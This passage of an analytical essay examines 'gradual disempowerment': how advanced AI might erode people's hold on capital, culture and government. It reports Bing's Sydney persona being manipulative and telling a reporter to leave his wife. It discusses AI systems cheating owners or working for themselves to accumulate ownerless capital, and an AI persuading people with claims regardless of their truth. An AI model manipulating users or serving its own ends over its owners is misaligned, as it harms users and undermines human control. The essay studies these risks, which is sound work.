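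Davidson argues that owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy because AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, companies could build more computers and run more copies, and competition would push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, leaving it nothing to save. If AI still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it and give the money to people. He expects economic power to end up with a small group of owners, but sees no reason why humanity as a whole should lose it.

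Christiano argues in *Machine intelligence and capital* that full automation could give investors a firmer hold on the economy than they have now, because they can own and control machines, land and ideas in a way that they can't own workers. A couple who pay for their daughter's medical training have no claim on her salary, but a company that builds a surgical robot keeps all the income it generates.

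### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares human owners of capital facing advanced AI with the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Before industrialization, a small landowning class held most of the capital in almost every society and controlled its politics. Factories, railways and canals needed huge investments, so the aristocracy looked well placed to own the new economy. Within 100 to 200 years, it had a minor role at best. Millidge attributes this mainly to a change in which form of capital was valuable. Factories earned more than fields and could expand much further, so industrialists who started with little overtook families who had owned land for centuries.

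Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists the full amount that the land was worth to industry. Suppose a field yields £100 a year beyond what the tenant needs to live on. The landlord knows farming, so he asks for nearly £100 in rent. A manufacturer could make £1,000 a year on the same field, but the landlord doesn't know that, and his neighbours also have fields to let. He settles for £120 and the manufacturer keeps £880. Millidge expects independent AI systems to profit in the same way from human investors who can't judge what a new venture is worth. If the original owners lost 1% of their share in each round of growth, they would have half of their original share after 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that established owners usually capture less than half of the new value. If they lost 50% of their share each round, they would have an eighth of it left after three rounds.

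In Britain, landowners' decline was slow and partly political. They still made up about half of Britain's very richest people around 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Some had moved into the new industries early. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester. Cheap American grain then cut farm rents, and in 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws. Readers who commented on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about what the history shows. One pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the surviving families and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty.

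A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the industrialists were people and could legally keep what they earned. Their rise shows that one group of owners can displace another, but not that machines can displace all owners. Another comment under the essay imagines an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats held some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers were devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their share. AI that really worked for its owners would put them in the same position, so Millidge's argument is much stronger if AI systems partly work for themselves.

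### Buying into firms that don't exist yet

Millidge argues that in a period of rapid change most of the growth comes from new firms, so an owner who tries to avoid the landowners' mistake by buying an index fund could miss it. An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500, and the new firms are not yet on any list. Some of them need so little outside money that their founders never have to sell much of the company.

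In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found that this problem was growing. They reported that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by the time they wrote. Americans couldn't then put shares in Elon Musk's company xAI directly into an ordinary retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it. Savers did have some indirect exposure to private AI firms, since anyone could buy shares in Microsoft, which owned part of OpenAI.

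A stock-market listing lets anyone buy shares in a company, but often only after its fastest growth. If a company's value rises from $1 billion to $500 billion before it lists and then doubles, an early backer who kept her whole stake has multiplied her money by up to 1,000, while a member of the public who bought at the listing has doubled theirs.

Davidson thinks AI advisers could solve this by investing for ordinary people as venture capital funds do for their clients. A commenter on his notes objected that the law, not a lack of good advice, kept most Americans and Canadians from investing in the leading AI companies. That legal barrier hurts ordinary savers and benefits rich people with access to private deals, but it gives AI no advantage over people, because an AI can't open a brokerage account.

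### Property needs someone to enforce it

Kulveit replied to Davidson that a share in a company is worth something only if a court will uphold it, and that people in the United States and Britain tend to see property rights as more stable than they are. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state, and asked why that would matter more once people lived on dividends instead of wages.

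One answer is that wages give people something to fall back on if they lose their wealth. A nurse who loses her savings can go back to work, but a retired nurse who loses her pension may have nothing. If a whole country lived on dividends, one change in the law could leave everyone with no income.

A valid deed can be worth little if the government changes the rules. After the Second World War, under American occupation, Japan's government made absentee landlords sell their farmland at fixed prices, and inflation soon reduced the payments to almost nothing. The land went to the tenants who farmed it, which most people would call an improvement. The landlords had been living on other people's work and had little to bargain with.

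Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, calls it odd to assume that AI could become able to do everything while the property law of 2025 stayed in place. It calls an AI that nobody can control a more realistic prospect, and says people's idea of property would probably change considerably if machines made everything abundant. If so, forecasts of who will own what in 2100 are unreliable, whether they favour people or machines.

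### Owners who collect the money and decide nothing

Owners may have little say even if their property is secure. Millidge observes that managers know far more about their company than shareholders do and care more about it, since a typical investor has money in hundreds of other companies. Shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses. He expects AI managers to widen this gap, because they would work faster than their owners and in industries that their owners didn't understand. People could then lose any practical chance of regaining control while they still owned nearly everything.

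Kulveit's example is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors were collecting customs duties by about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The present king has neither power, though the office still acts in his name. Another reader objected that kings hadn't just drifted into this position. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. On this view, the monarchy better illustrates a takeover by force than a gradual loss of power.

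Davidson's own argument leaves room for owners to lose control. He doubts that competition would push anyone to let AI own capital, because a person could compete just as well by letting her AI maximize profit without oversight. She would keep the money but no longer decide how her company made it. She could order it to stop polluting a river, for example, but only if she found out and was willing to accept a lower return. By spending her dividends, she could still influence firms that sell to people, but she would have much less influence over firms that sell only to other machine-run firms.

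### When a rival reinvests everything

Owners can also fall behind simply by enjoying their income. Suppose people earn 20% a year on their capital and spend 5 percentage points of that, so their wealth grows by 15%. A rival pool of capital also earns 20% and reinvests all of it. Each year the ratio of human wealth to the pool is multiplied by 1.15/1.20, or about 0.958. It halves after

ln 2 / ln(1.20/1.15) ≈ 16 years.

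This is less alarming than it sounds. If the pool starts with 1% of all capital, it has 2% after 16 years and needs about 108 years to reach half. If it starts with 10%, it has 18% after 16 years and reaches half after about 52. People become almost ten times richer in the first 16 years, so their loss is purely relative. The speed of that loss also depends on how much they spend. If they spent only one point of their 20%, the ratio would take about 83 years to halve. The longer periods are not literal forecasts, since 15% growth for 108 years would multiply human wealth more than three million times.

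Whether humanity's share of capital falls depends on whether a person owns the pool. If a billionaire who never spends anything owns it, that share stays at 100%, and the calculation only describes how his wealth overtakes everyone else's.

### How capital could end up without a human owner

The most direct route would be a law letting AI systems own property. Existing law gives them no such right, as a comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* notes. But legislatures have made companies legal persons and could do the same for AI. Davidson can imagine this happening as people use AI systems more and come to empathise with them. Voters fond of an AI companion might think it unfair that the companion can't keep what it earns.

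Existing law also allows a company to have no owners. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer of the same name, has no shareholders, only a stated purpose and a board. If AI systems filled such a board, the foundation would in effect own itself. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that the laws of some American states might already allow something similar. A person would set up a company as its only member, sign an agreement putting software in control, and then withdraw. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

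Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts to hold a growing share of wealth, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year. At a 20% return, the assets of a foundation that spent only this minimum would grow as fast as the human owners' wealth in the calculation, and those of a foundation that avoided the rule would grow faster.

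People could also own capital without controlling it. A man could leave his fortune to his descendants but order an AI trustee to reinvest every penny for 200 years. Official statistics would presumably count the money as the descendants', but nobody alive could spend it or change how the trustee invests it. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending quickly, and Trammell and Patel think AI may make such commitments easier to enforce.

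Scott Alexander described a more complete version in his 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*. A company that makes car batteries replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots. Banks whose only goal is growth then replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other factories instead of being sold to families. The economy keeps growing without serving anyone. The story leaves out who owns the banks, though. Tracing shares back far enough normally leads to a person, unless the chain ends in a foundation or in companies that own one another.

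None of these routes looks like the default. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build independent AI agents instead of ones that follow human instructions. He expects them to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from firms that give their systems a little more autonomy each year. A large pool of ownerless capital would therefore arise only if the law changed, owners neglected their capital for a long time, or AI cheated them. This makes the argument about ownerless capital the weakest part of the reply to Davidson. Much less has to go wrong for people to lose control of capital they still own.

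### Competition for land and energy

A relative loss can become an absolute one if machines multiply and drive up the price of land and energy. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered this possibility in their work on AI and income distribution. In that case, people who have only their labour to sell may be unable to afford what they need to live, while people who own land or power stations gain from the higher prices.

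This could be a long way off. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, with few signs of an increase. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the resource share to rise towards 100% only if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. The danger also exists even if machines own nothing, since a rich person's data centres use as much electricity as an ownerless company's.

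### All people, or a few of them

Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own the capital and ask which people. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so each extra piece of capital earned less, and wages rose. But a robot that needs no worker stays useful however many robots there are. Once machines can replace people everywhere, this limit on concentration disappears, and nearly everything eventually belongs to those who were richest at the time and to whichever of their heirs save the most.

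Current holdings of American shares show how far this could go. The figures are for publicly traded shares that households owned in 2023.

| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up around half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and cheap houses contribute nothing to automated production.

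Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share of income falls to zero only in extreme cases. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. Capital can keep growing that fast only if its return always covers wear, obsolescence and the 3–5% or so that savers want for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because new chips soon make last year's less valuable. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with 5–10% under an old rule of thumb for equipment in general. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could settle at 50%, 60% or 70%. Workers would then keep a substantial income, but if share ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now, a tenth of the population would still receive most of the income from capital.

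Access to AI advice might also keep inequality at its present level. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone will have equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return on their investments. Trammell and Patel think the gap in returns between rich and poor investors is unlikely to vanish, because some investments are open only to people with large sums.

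Stratechery questions whether any of this would matter if machines could give everyone every material thing they wanted. It also predicts that people would keep paying for human company, art and conversation, so some work would remain. These points may well answer the worry about poverty, but they don't answer the worry that people would lose influence.

In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-writer of *Gradual Disempowerment* rejected its starting point and, citing Millidge, predicted that AI systems will end up owning the capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. Zvi likewise writes in *Dos Capital* that one of the essay's unstated assumptions is that the world will keep supporting human life at all. The two sides disagree about humanity's total share, but neither expects most people to keep much economic power by default.

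People in poor countries are in the worst position. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Stiglitz, point out that these countries have been catching up because they had plenty of workers whom imported machines could make more productive. Once machines no longer need workers, poor countries can't catch up this way. A garment worker in Bangladesh would lose her wage, probably owns no shares, and can't vote in the countries whose governments could tax shareholders.

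## What happens to culture when machines make and spread it

People who keep their wealth can choose how to spend it, but they learn much of what they want from those around them. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They expect people to lose influence over it if machines write most stories, spread them and decide which ones people see.

"Gradual Disempowerment" takes its account of how culture changes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who applied ideas from evolutionary biology to culture in the 1980s. A cultural variant is something that people copy from one another, such as a recipe, a prayer or a political opinion. A variant becomes common if people copy it often, whether or not it does any good. People pass on bread recipes because bread feeds them, but they also pass on chain letters because the letters threaten bad luck to anyone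 who throws them away.

Until now every cultural variant has needed living people to carry it, which has limited how much harm it could do. In 1856 and 1857 many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and bring better herds. Perhaps 40,000 people starved, and the prophecy lost most of its following. Communities with ruinous customs also tend to lose ground to their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues call this a guardrail, though an imperfect one. Foot-binding, for example, crippled Chinese girls but could last for centuries because women with bound feet still married and raised daughters.

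### Carriers that come to no harm

An invented example shows how machines could weaken the guardrail. Suppose each person who holds a certain belief accounts for 1.2 believers a year later, counting herself and anyone she convinces. But the belief ruins 30% of them, who can't pass it on. Each year the number of active believers changes by a factor of

1.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.84.

A following of 1,000 falls to about 175 in ten years. Now add machines that repeat the belief and suffer nothing from it. If they make 0.5 new copies for every existing one, the factor becomes

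0.84 + 0.5 = 1.34,

and 1,000 copies grow to almost 19,000 in ten years, although many of the new "believers" are chatbots or automated accounts. Without machines, the belief dies out if it ruins more than about 17% of its carriers. With them, it can ruin 58% and still hold its numbers.

These figures only illustrate the mechanism, and they leave out competing beliefs. If machines also make 0.5 copies of a harmless rival belief for each existing one, the rival grows by a factor of 1.7. The harmful belief still spreads, but more slowly than the rival, and it may die out because people have limited attention. To keep pace, it would need about 0.86 machine-made copies for each existing one, so the danger depends more on which beliefs machines copy than on how much they copy overall.

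Some scholars reject this way of thinking about culture. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) argues that people change ideas by thinking them through, and that these deliberate changes overwhelm the random ones on which natural selection works, so a theory of selection has to treat people as passive imitators. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of which ideas will prevail. The calculation assumes only that ruined people stop spreading the belief, and it would work even if every believer reworded it. But it leaves out people who see the harm coming and change their minds, which is a common way for a society to drop a bad idea.

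### Hanson's claim that culture was already drifting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the check on harmful customs was failing long before AI. In his 2024 essay "Beware Cultural Drift", he argued that the world once had many small cultures, and that famine, war and disease removed the ones with bad habits. Today much of the world shares one culture in many respects, so there are fewer alternatives to compare it with, and peace and wealth keep almost every culture alive. Customs also change faster now, and little removes the harmful changes, so they can build up.

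Hanson's main example is the falling birth rate. South Korean women had an average of 0.72 children in 2023, well below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. At that rate, each generation is about a third as large as the one before, so the culture that produces it can last only if people raised in other cultures adopt it. Hanson expects groups that have many children and keep to themselves, such as the Amish, to make up a growing share of the population.

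But many people have small families because they want them. A custom can be good for the people who follow it even if it reduces their numbers, so low birth rates are weak evidence that culture has stopped serving people. If Hanson is right that selection has become weak, Kulveit and colleagues' guardrail was protecting people less than they suggest, and AI would speed up a drift that had already begun.

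### Machines as authors

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues named this subject in their 2023 article "Machine Culture". *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the article as extending the study of cultural evolution to machines that generate, transmit and select variants. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) divides the subject in the same way. A printing press only transmitted culture, since people wrote the books and chose which ones to print.

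Machines already produce a great deal of the music and writing that costs little to make. The music streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it received more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of new uploads. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 web articles and estimated that machines wrote about half of the new ones in early 2025. Detectors make mistakes, and both figures measure how much machines make, not how much people read or hear. AI tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening on Deezer, and the company suspected that much of that came from bots used to collect royalties.

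Work that people and machines write together is harder to count. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites an estimate that AI had altered up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts by early 2024. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with news writing from 2023–2024. Words that AI overuses became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by 15.1% on average, while comparable words became 4.5% less common.

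Writers may paste in a chatbot's sentences without changing their own vocabulary, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in unscripted speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, they studied 737,083 hours of podcasts. They compared each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often with a mixture of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" in about 44% more episodes than the comparison predicted. On sports podcasts, its use fell slightly.

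"Delve" later dropped to 15% below the predicted level on the science and technology podcasts, possibly because people had begun to mock it as a sign of AI writing and newer models used it less. *Opinion paper*, on AI in the study of science, describes a similar reversal in scientific writing and suggests the same two reasons. But "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, stayed more common in the podcasts. People may be able to reject a machine's influence when they notice it, but still keep the influence they don't notice.

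Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker pattern in a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, which searched 22 million words of podcast conversation for 20 words associated with AI. Fourteen became more common and six, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common. Only seven of the 20 changes were statistically significant, and they left open whether AI was the cause.

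Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. People also pick up words from one another, but one company's chatbot can influence millions of people at once.

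Machines can also give people ideas that they might never have found by themselves. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional players began studying and copying its moves. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) recreated this on a small scale with 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations had three machines in the first generation. The machines practised on 1,000 problems in the time that people practised on six. The experiment tested whether people would keep the machines' strategies after the machines had gone. People remain dependent on a machine for a strategy unless they can learn it and teach it to others.

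### Machines as carriers

A carrier passes on a view that may have come from someone else. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI's ability to persuade people of a view with that of skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows the average change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

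| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them.

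The AI's advantage came from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very bad at telling when a persuader had made false claims.

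In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change a person's politics permanently. A chatbot that someone talks to every day could keep renewing the effect, but the experiments didn't test this. The researchers also paid people to sit through the conversation, whereas most people can ignore a message from a stranger.

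Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, to spread because few people have a friend with endless patience and affection. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's charity, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed almost 1,000 adults for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less, though loneliness may have led them to use it more. Companions can distort an individual user's beliefs, and they could also affect the wider culture if people came to learn their manners, opinions and expectations of love mainly from chatbots.

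When people grow attached to an AI model, it can become harder to switch off, whether or not it is good for them. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. But OpenAI was still able to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Sydney

A machine's behaviour can also survive without its makers' support. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, manipulative or hostile. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days, but users had already posted many of them online and newspapers had reported them.

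Companies train new models on web text, some of which is now about Sydney. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even another company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, readily behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, though companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this. The researchers see Sydney as an early example of a cultural variant that spreads because machines can easily represent and reproduce it, although it has done little harm.

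The Sydney case suggests that culture could escape human control, but the evidence is limited. People did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or frightening. A model's ability to imitate a character is also weak evidence of such an escape, since a model can imitate Hamlet after a few lines of prompting. The case does show that a company can remove a behaviour from its product without removing it from the text used to train the next one. A more harmful pattern might persist in the same way, even if nobody admired it.

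### Machines as selectors

Recommendation software has selected the videos and posts people see for well over a decade. Language models can now also read two texts and choose between them. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models prefer writing by other models.

The researchers took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person and others written by AI models. They gave a model a human description and an AI description of the same item, once in each order, and had it choose which to recommend. Human judges made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often the models and the human judges chose the text written by GPT-4.

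| Item | AI models | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap was smaller for papers and disappeared for films. The human percentages are rough because only 13 people judged the descriptions, and all the models are now old. The models might also have responded to some real quality in the AI descriptions that the human judges missed.

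Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The difference was only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the study would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. So the models shared a preference for model-written text in general, rather than each favouring its own. A shared preference may matter more for culture, because a text that one model prefers will probably be preferred by the others.

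This taste could change how people write long before machines make most choices. Using the product figures, suppose that 36% of shoppers who choose for themselves prefer an AI-written description, and that 89% of AI shopping assistants do. A seller does better with the AI-written version once assistants make about 26% of the choices, because

0.26 × 89% + 0.74 × 36% ≈ 50%.

People would still make nearly three-quarters of the choices, and most of those shoppers would see a style they like less. Job applicants could face the same pressure. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, note that both applicants and employers increasingly use language models. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of buying AI help to get past an AI judge a "gate tax".

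### Can people with money choose their culture?

Tom Davidson thinks people can remain in charge of culture as its customers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that if people still have most of the money, producers will have to give them what they want. He agrees that some content will exploit people's weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok does already. But he argues that the people it exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and the next generation will copy those who flourish instead. An ideology that called for human extinction would also have to overcome people's strong instinct to stay alive.

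Kulveit replied that Davidson was thinking too much like an economist. Economists usually take preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so a company that makes most of the culture can shape what its customers will want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts on X (formerly Twitter) whose owners live in India and Pakistan and have little money. He claimed that these accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than their owners. In November 2025, X began showing where accounts were based, and reporters found that many popular accounts about American politics were run from abroad. Their findings support Kulveit's point about who writes such posts, but not his claim about the posts' effect on Musk.

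Davidson answered that people would own the machines that make culture, and so would still control what shapes their preferences. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. An owner may want only the income, and companies that compete for attention will make whatever attracts the most of it. Davidson's point makes it less likely that machines would pursue a culture of their own, but it does little to show that people would, on reflection, choose the culture the machines made.

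Smoking shows that people can turn away from something that visibly harms them, but that this can take decades. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General warned that smoking caused cancer, and about 12% did in 2022. Smoking declined despite expensive advertising, but with the help of doctors, taxes and bans. A harmful habit that took a new form every few months might change too quickly for such a response to work. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that societies need time to develop "antibodies" against new cultural risks.

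Davidson's argument applies best to practices that make individuals do worse than their neighbours. When a man neglects his job to talk to a chatbot, others can see the harm and avoid doing the same. But someone who lets AI choose his news, investments and vote may do better than his neighbours, who then copy him. If everyone does this, people may lose their influence over society without anyone visibly doing worse than their neighbours.

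Davidson suggests that people who profit from handing control to AI might adopt beliefs that justify it, such as successionism, the view that it would be good for AI to replace humanity. He doubts that culture would change that much, partly because big changes often happen when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. One reply was that old people lose most of their cultural influence well before they die, once they retire and fall out of touch.

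### Voltaire and the one per cent

Another reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compared AI authors to Voltaire. The aristocrats at the French court read him even though he attacked their privileges, and writers like him persuaded some of them to give up power. The reader thought this happened partly because wit was scarce. The court would probably have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered it, but it couldn't find one.

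Advanced AI would end that scarcity. The reader imagined that groups favouring human control paid for 1% of the AI systems producing content, and groups favouring AI control paid for the other 99%. If 1% was enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, the two sides would compete on equal terms, and people could choose the side they found more appealing. The reader also thought Voltaire had succeeded partly because he was right, and hoped AI would persuade people to give up power only if they really should.

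Deezer's figures support the first part of this argument. Machines supplied a third of new tracks, but those tracks received almost none of the listening, so producing more doesn't guarantee an audience. The persuasion experiments are less encouraging about the second part, because false claims worked about as well as true ones. And if the effects of persuasion fade within months, the side that can afford to reach people repeatedly has an advantage, even if its arguments are no better.

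The outcome would also depend on whether readers or software choose what people read. Suppose the two sides publish 1,000 articles a day, ten of them in favour of human control, and a woman reads 20. If she can search for what she wants, she can read all ten. If software picks her 20 at random, she will see one of the ten about every five days. If the software ranks the other 990 higher for their style or message, she may never see one, even if she would have liked it.

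## What happens when states need fewer citizens

Voters can remove a government even if software chose most of what they read about it. Governments also have reasons to keep people fairly content between elections, because people pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff offices and courts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these reasons while making the state more capable.

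### Who pays for the state

Taxes on work pay for a large part of government in rich countries. In the 38 mostly rich countries covered by the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions brought in an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023, and personal income tax another 23.7%. Some of the income tax comes from pensions, rents and dividends, but employees' pay was the largest source in all 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) broke it down, and it supplied 60–80% in 15 of them. If that range holds for the average country, taxes on work bring in roughly 40–45% of tax revenue. Value-added tax (VAT) on purchases, much of it paid by workers, supplies another fifth. Tax on company profits supplies only about 12%.

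In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine what could replace taxes on work. A government that takes a third of wages collects 20% of national income if wages make up 60% of that income, but less than 2% if wages shrink to 5%. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing what people buy. If AI systems later absorbed most of what the economy produced, sales to people would be too small to tax, and the government would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the human discount rate, which measures how strongly people prefer having something now to having it later. Economists often put this rate at around 4%. At that rate, a tax on $1 trillion of AI capital would raise $40 billion a year for people, and the rest of the capital's earnings could go into further growth.

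So governments could probably stay solvent, but they might no longer depend on their citizens for money. If a government pays a woman $20,000 a year out of its taxes on AI companies and collects $4,000 of it back through taxes on what she buys, she still counts as a taxpayer, but the government would save $16,000 a year by abandoning her. Korinek and Lockwood work out the best tax for a government that wants to make people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep wanting to.

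Tax revenue showed no sign of this by 2024, when it reached a record 34.1% of national income in the average OECD country. The OECD (2025) reported that governments had raised effective tax rates on labour to cover their spending. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, considers the worry about the tax base overstated. It points to the long stability of labour's share of US income and warns that taxing capital more heavily would discourage investment. That is a good argument against changing the tax system now, but it is weaker as a forecast, because earlier machines left people plenty of other work to do and advanced AI may not.

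### The oil argument applied to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument about oil-rich governments to AI. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people either make them money or can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. AI resembles oil in that few companies and countries can afford to develop it, and whoever controls it can earn money without most of the population. A government has no financial reason to fund a school whose pupils will never pay tax, even if parents always want a human teacher for their children. A country that taxes its AI companies to give everyone an income may fall behind one that doesn't.

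Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and has to plan for the day when the oil runs out. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly argues that once production and military power no longer depend on population size, elites will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, though he presents this as an extreme and unlikely case. He also suggests that a few AI companies could gain the leverage that workers lost. They could disrupt a country as a general strike does now, by cutting off its access to their systems, so the government would have to please them rather than the public.

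The comparison with oil has several weaknesses. An oil field can't move, so its country's government can seize it or tax it heavily. An AI company can write its software in one country, run it in a second and report its profits in a third. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments could lose wage taxes without gaining much from AI profits. That would leave them short of money, nearly the opposite of an oil state's position.

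Many countries also already have elections, and the studies of oil suggest that established democracies mostly withstood oil wealth. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions protected Norway, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the resource curse. One warning sign they suggest watching for is government revenue that starts to resemble an oil state's. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But Norway has remained a democracy, so this sign would show only that a government had come to depend less on its people, not that it had begun to neglect them.

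Even autocrats with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last, because AI could detect a revolt early and cheap drones could defeat it. Oman is also better evidence about welfare than about influence, because its people gained hospitals but little say over their government.

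AI could also help citizens watch the state. A local reporter would need months to read the 4,000 contracts her city signed last year, but an AI system could search them overnight for companies owned by councillors' relatives. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that many problems of oversight could be solved if everybody had an AI that actively represented their political interests. But the reporter can search only what the city publishes, whereas a government can often force companies to hand over private messages. Whether AI makes the state more accountable would depend heavily on laws about access to information and on courts that enforce them against the government.

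### Soldiers who can refuse

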